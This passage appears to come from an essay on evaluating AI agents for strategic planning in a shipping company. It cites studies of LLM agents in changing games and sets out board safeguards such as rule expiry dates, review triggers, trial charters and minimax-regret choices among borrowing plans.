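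Here $c$ is the moment of the change, $T$ is how long the test continues, $u_t$ is the agent's result and $u_t^*$ is the informed planner's. The company needs both measures because the agent that does better on one may do worse on the other. Suppose the company simulates a fall in demand and tests two agents that decide every three months.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters to recover | 8 | 3 |
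| Shortfall per quarter until then | $1 million | $6 million |
| Loss after the shift | $8 million | $18 million |
| Loss in runs without a change | none | $4 million |

Agent B recovers sooner but loses more, perhaps because it sells ships in a hurry. It also reacts to changes that never happened, which only a control run can reveal. A third version of the test should restore the old conditions, as Run and Ding recommend for memory methods.

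In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested agents in a grid game that changes during play. The agent has to collect three parts of a key and leave through a door, but sees only the squares around it. Every 25 steps the conditions change, which can make its moves less reliable or more heavily penalized. After 100 steps its own abilities change too. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 48 per cent of games on the smallest grid and 26 per cent on the largest. Results for GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 3 models were also between 22 and 50 per cent.

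These low scores don't show how much harm the changes did, because the agents also faced hidden rules and unreliable observations. The published success rates also don't measure recovery time. With 50 games per grid size, each rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, too large to rank the models reliably.

A simulation can supply 150 independent outcomes in a day, but it contains only the kinds of change its designers thought of. An agent that recovers well from a simulated fall in demand has shown that it can revise a plan, but we still don't know whether it would recognize a new kind of slump.

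### Can AI do a strategist's work?

Some scholars doubt that AI should make strategic decisions at all. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay separate prediction from judgement, which includes deciding how much to value each outcome. They argue that by making prediction easier, AI makes human judgement more important, especially in strategy, where goals conflict and good data are scarce.

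Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a different objection in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI learns from the past and tends to reproduce it, while people can form a theory that contradicts the existing data and then test it by experiment. A language model trained on everything written by Galileo's time would have placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Earlier attempts at powered flight had failed, but the Wright brothers worked out which problems they had to solve.

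Felipe Csaszar and two colleagues reported contrary evidence the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*. They found that language models could write and assess business plans about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But investors often choose badly, so a model that agrees with them may not pick plans that succeed in the long term.

There is now good evidence that AI can do more than repeat the past. AI systems have solved important open problems in mathematics, superhuman Go programs led professionals to new openings, and several models rejected the most recent precedent in the 2026 war. Mathematics and Go have fixed rules and quick ways to check an answer, but a new theory of the shipping market may take ten years to prove wrong, whether a person or an AI proposes it.

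Studies of strategic play give more specific reasons for caution. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play games with hidden information, such as a version of poker, and trained simple statistical tools to read the models' estimates of the hidden facts from their internal activity. These estimates were usually more accurate than the models' stated answers, but the models gave too much weight to the first and latest observations. They also often failed to act on their internal estimates. Choosing the best action based on those estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games.

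The main experiments used open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to today's best systems. The results still suggest that a company should test an agent's decisions as well as its stated beliefs. Wu and Hu (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, found that agents lost track of their plans in long games of StarCraft II, but the newest model they tested was GPT-4o, so this is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

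The objection about judgement is stronger, because no forecast can settle how much risk the owners should accept for a higher return. The lack of proof applies to people too. A chief executive who makes five big decisions a year would need at least 30 years to show that 60 per cent of them are right rather than half. Companies trust executives anyway, partly because they can question and replace them. But ten copies of the same model, unlike ten chief executives, would probably all make the same mistakes.

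### Limiting the damage of a wrong window

Since no available test can prove that an agent's strategic advice is sound, the company should also make bad advice less costly. One way is to give every standing rule an expiry date, after which it lapses unless the board renews it. Suppose a review costs $R$ and reliably finds any problem, conditions change with probability $h$ a year, and an outdated rule costs $D$ a year. If change is fairly rare, reviewing every $T$ years costs about $R/T+hDT/2$ a year, which is lowest when

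$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2R}{hD}}$$

If a review costs $200,000, the chance of change is 10 per cent a year and the loss is $1 million a year, the best interval between reviews is two years, the same as for the new Colorado River guidelines. If the review cost four times as much, the interval would double to four years.

The agent's test results should also be relied on only for a limited time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that a model's latest benchmark result predicted its next one better than the average of all earlier results did. The error was about a third lower with yearly data and a fifth lower with monthly data.

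A fixed expiry date may come too late, so the board should also state in advance which events would trigger an early review. If it buys ships because it expects no new rival on a route, the triggers might be a rival's order for two or more suitable ships, or eight weeks of freight rates below $1,500. Each trigger needs a number, and someone besides the agent that made the plan should watch it, because the agent might overlook the same thing again. With five independent triggers, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41 per cent. A trigger should therefore only start a review, and the board should decide whether to reverse the plan. The expiry date is still needed for changes that nobody listed.

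Reversible steps reduce the loss from a wrong decision. Suppose a company that buys a ship for a new route at once has a 60 per cent chance of earning $15 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing $20 million, an expected gain of $1 million. If it first hires a ship for a year at an extra cost of $2 million, and that year shows whether the route works, it can buy only in the good case. The expected gain rises to $7 million. The trial is worth much less if the main danger is a change in the fifth year, which a one-year trial can't reveal.

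The board can also choose a plan that does acceptably well under several histories, without first deciding which one the future will resemble. The table gives invented profits, in millions of dollars, for three levels of borrowing. The last column shows each plan's largest regret, which is the most its profit falls short of the best plan's profit under the same history.

| Plan | Like the past five good years | Like the full 30 years | Like the industry's worst slump | Largest regret |
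|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy borrowing | 100 | 20 | −150 | 160 |
| Moderate borrowing | 70 | 40 | −20 | 30 |
| Little borrowing | 30 | 25 | 10 | 70 |

An agent with a five-year window would recommend heavy borrowing. Moderate borrowing has the smallest possible regret and is never worse than second best. If the board gives the worst slump a 10 per cent chance, heavy borrowing has a higher expected profit than moderate borrowing only if the good years have more than a 62 per cent chance of continuing.

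The result still depends on which histories the board includes. The same rule would favour borrowing heavily if the board left out the worst slump, and borrowing little if it added a deeper one in which the three plans returned −300, −120 and −10.
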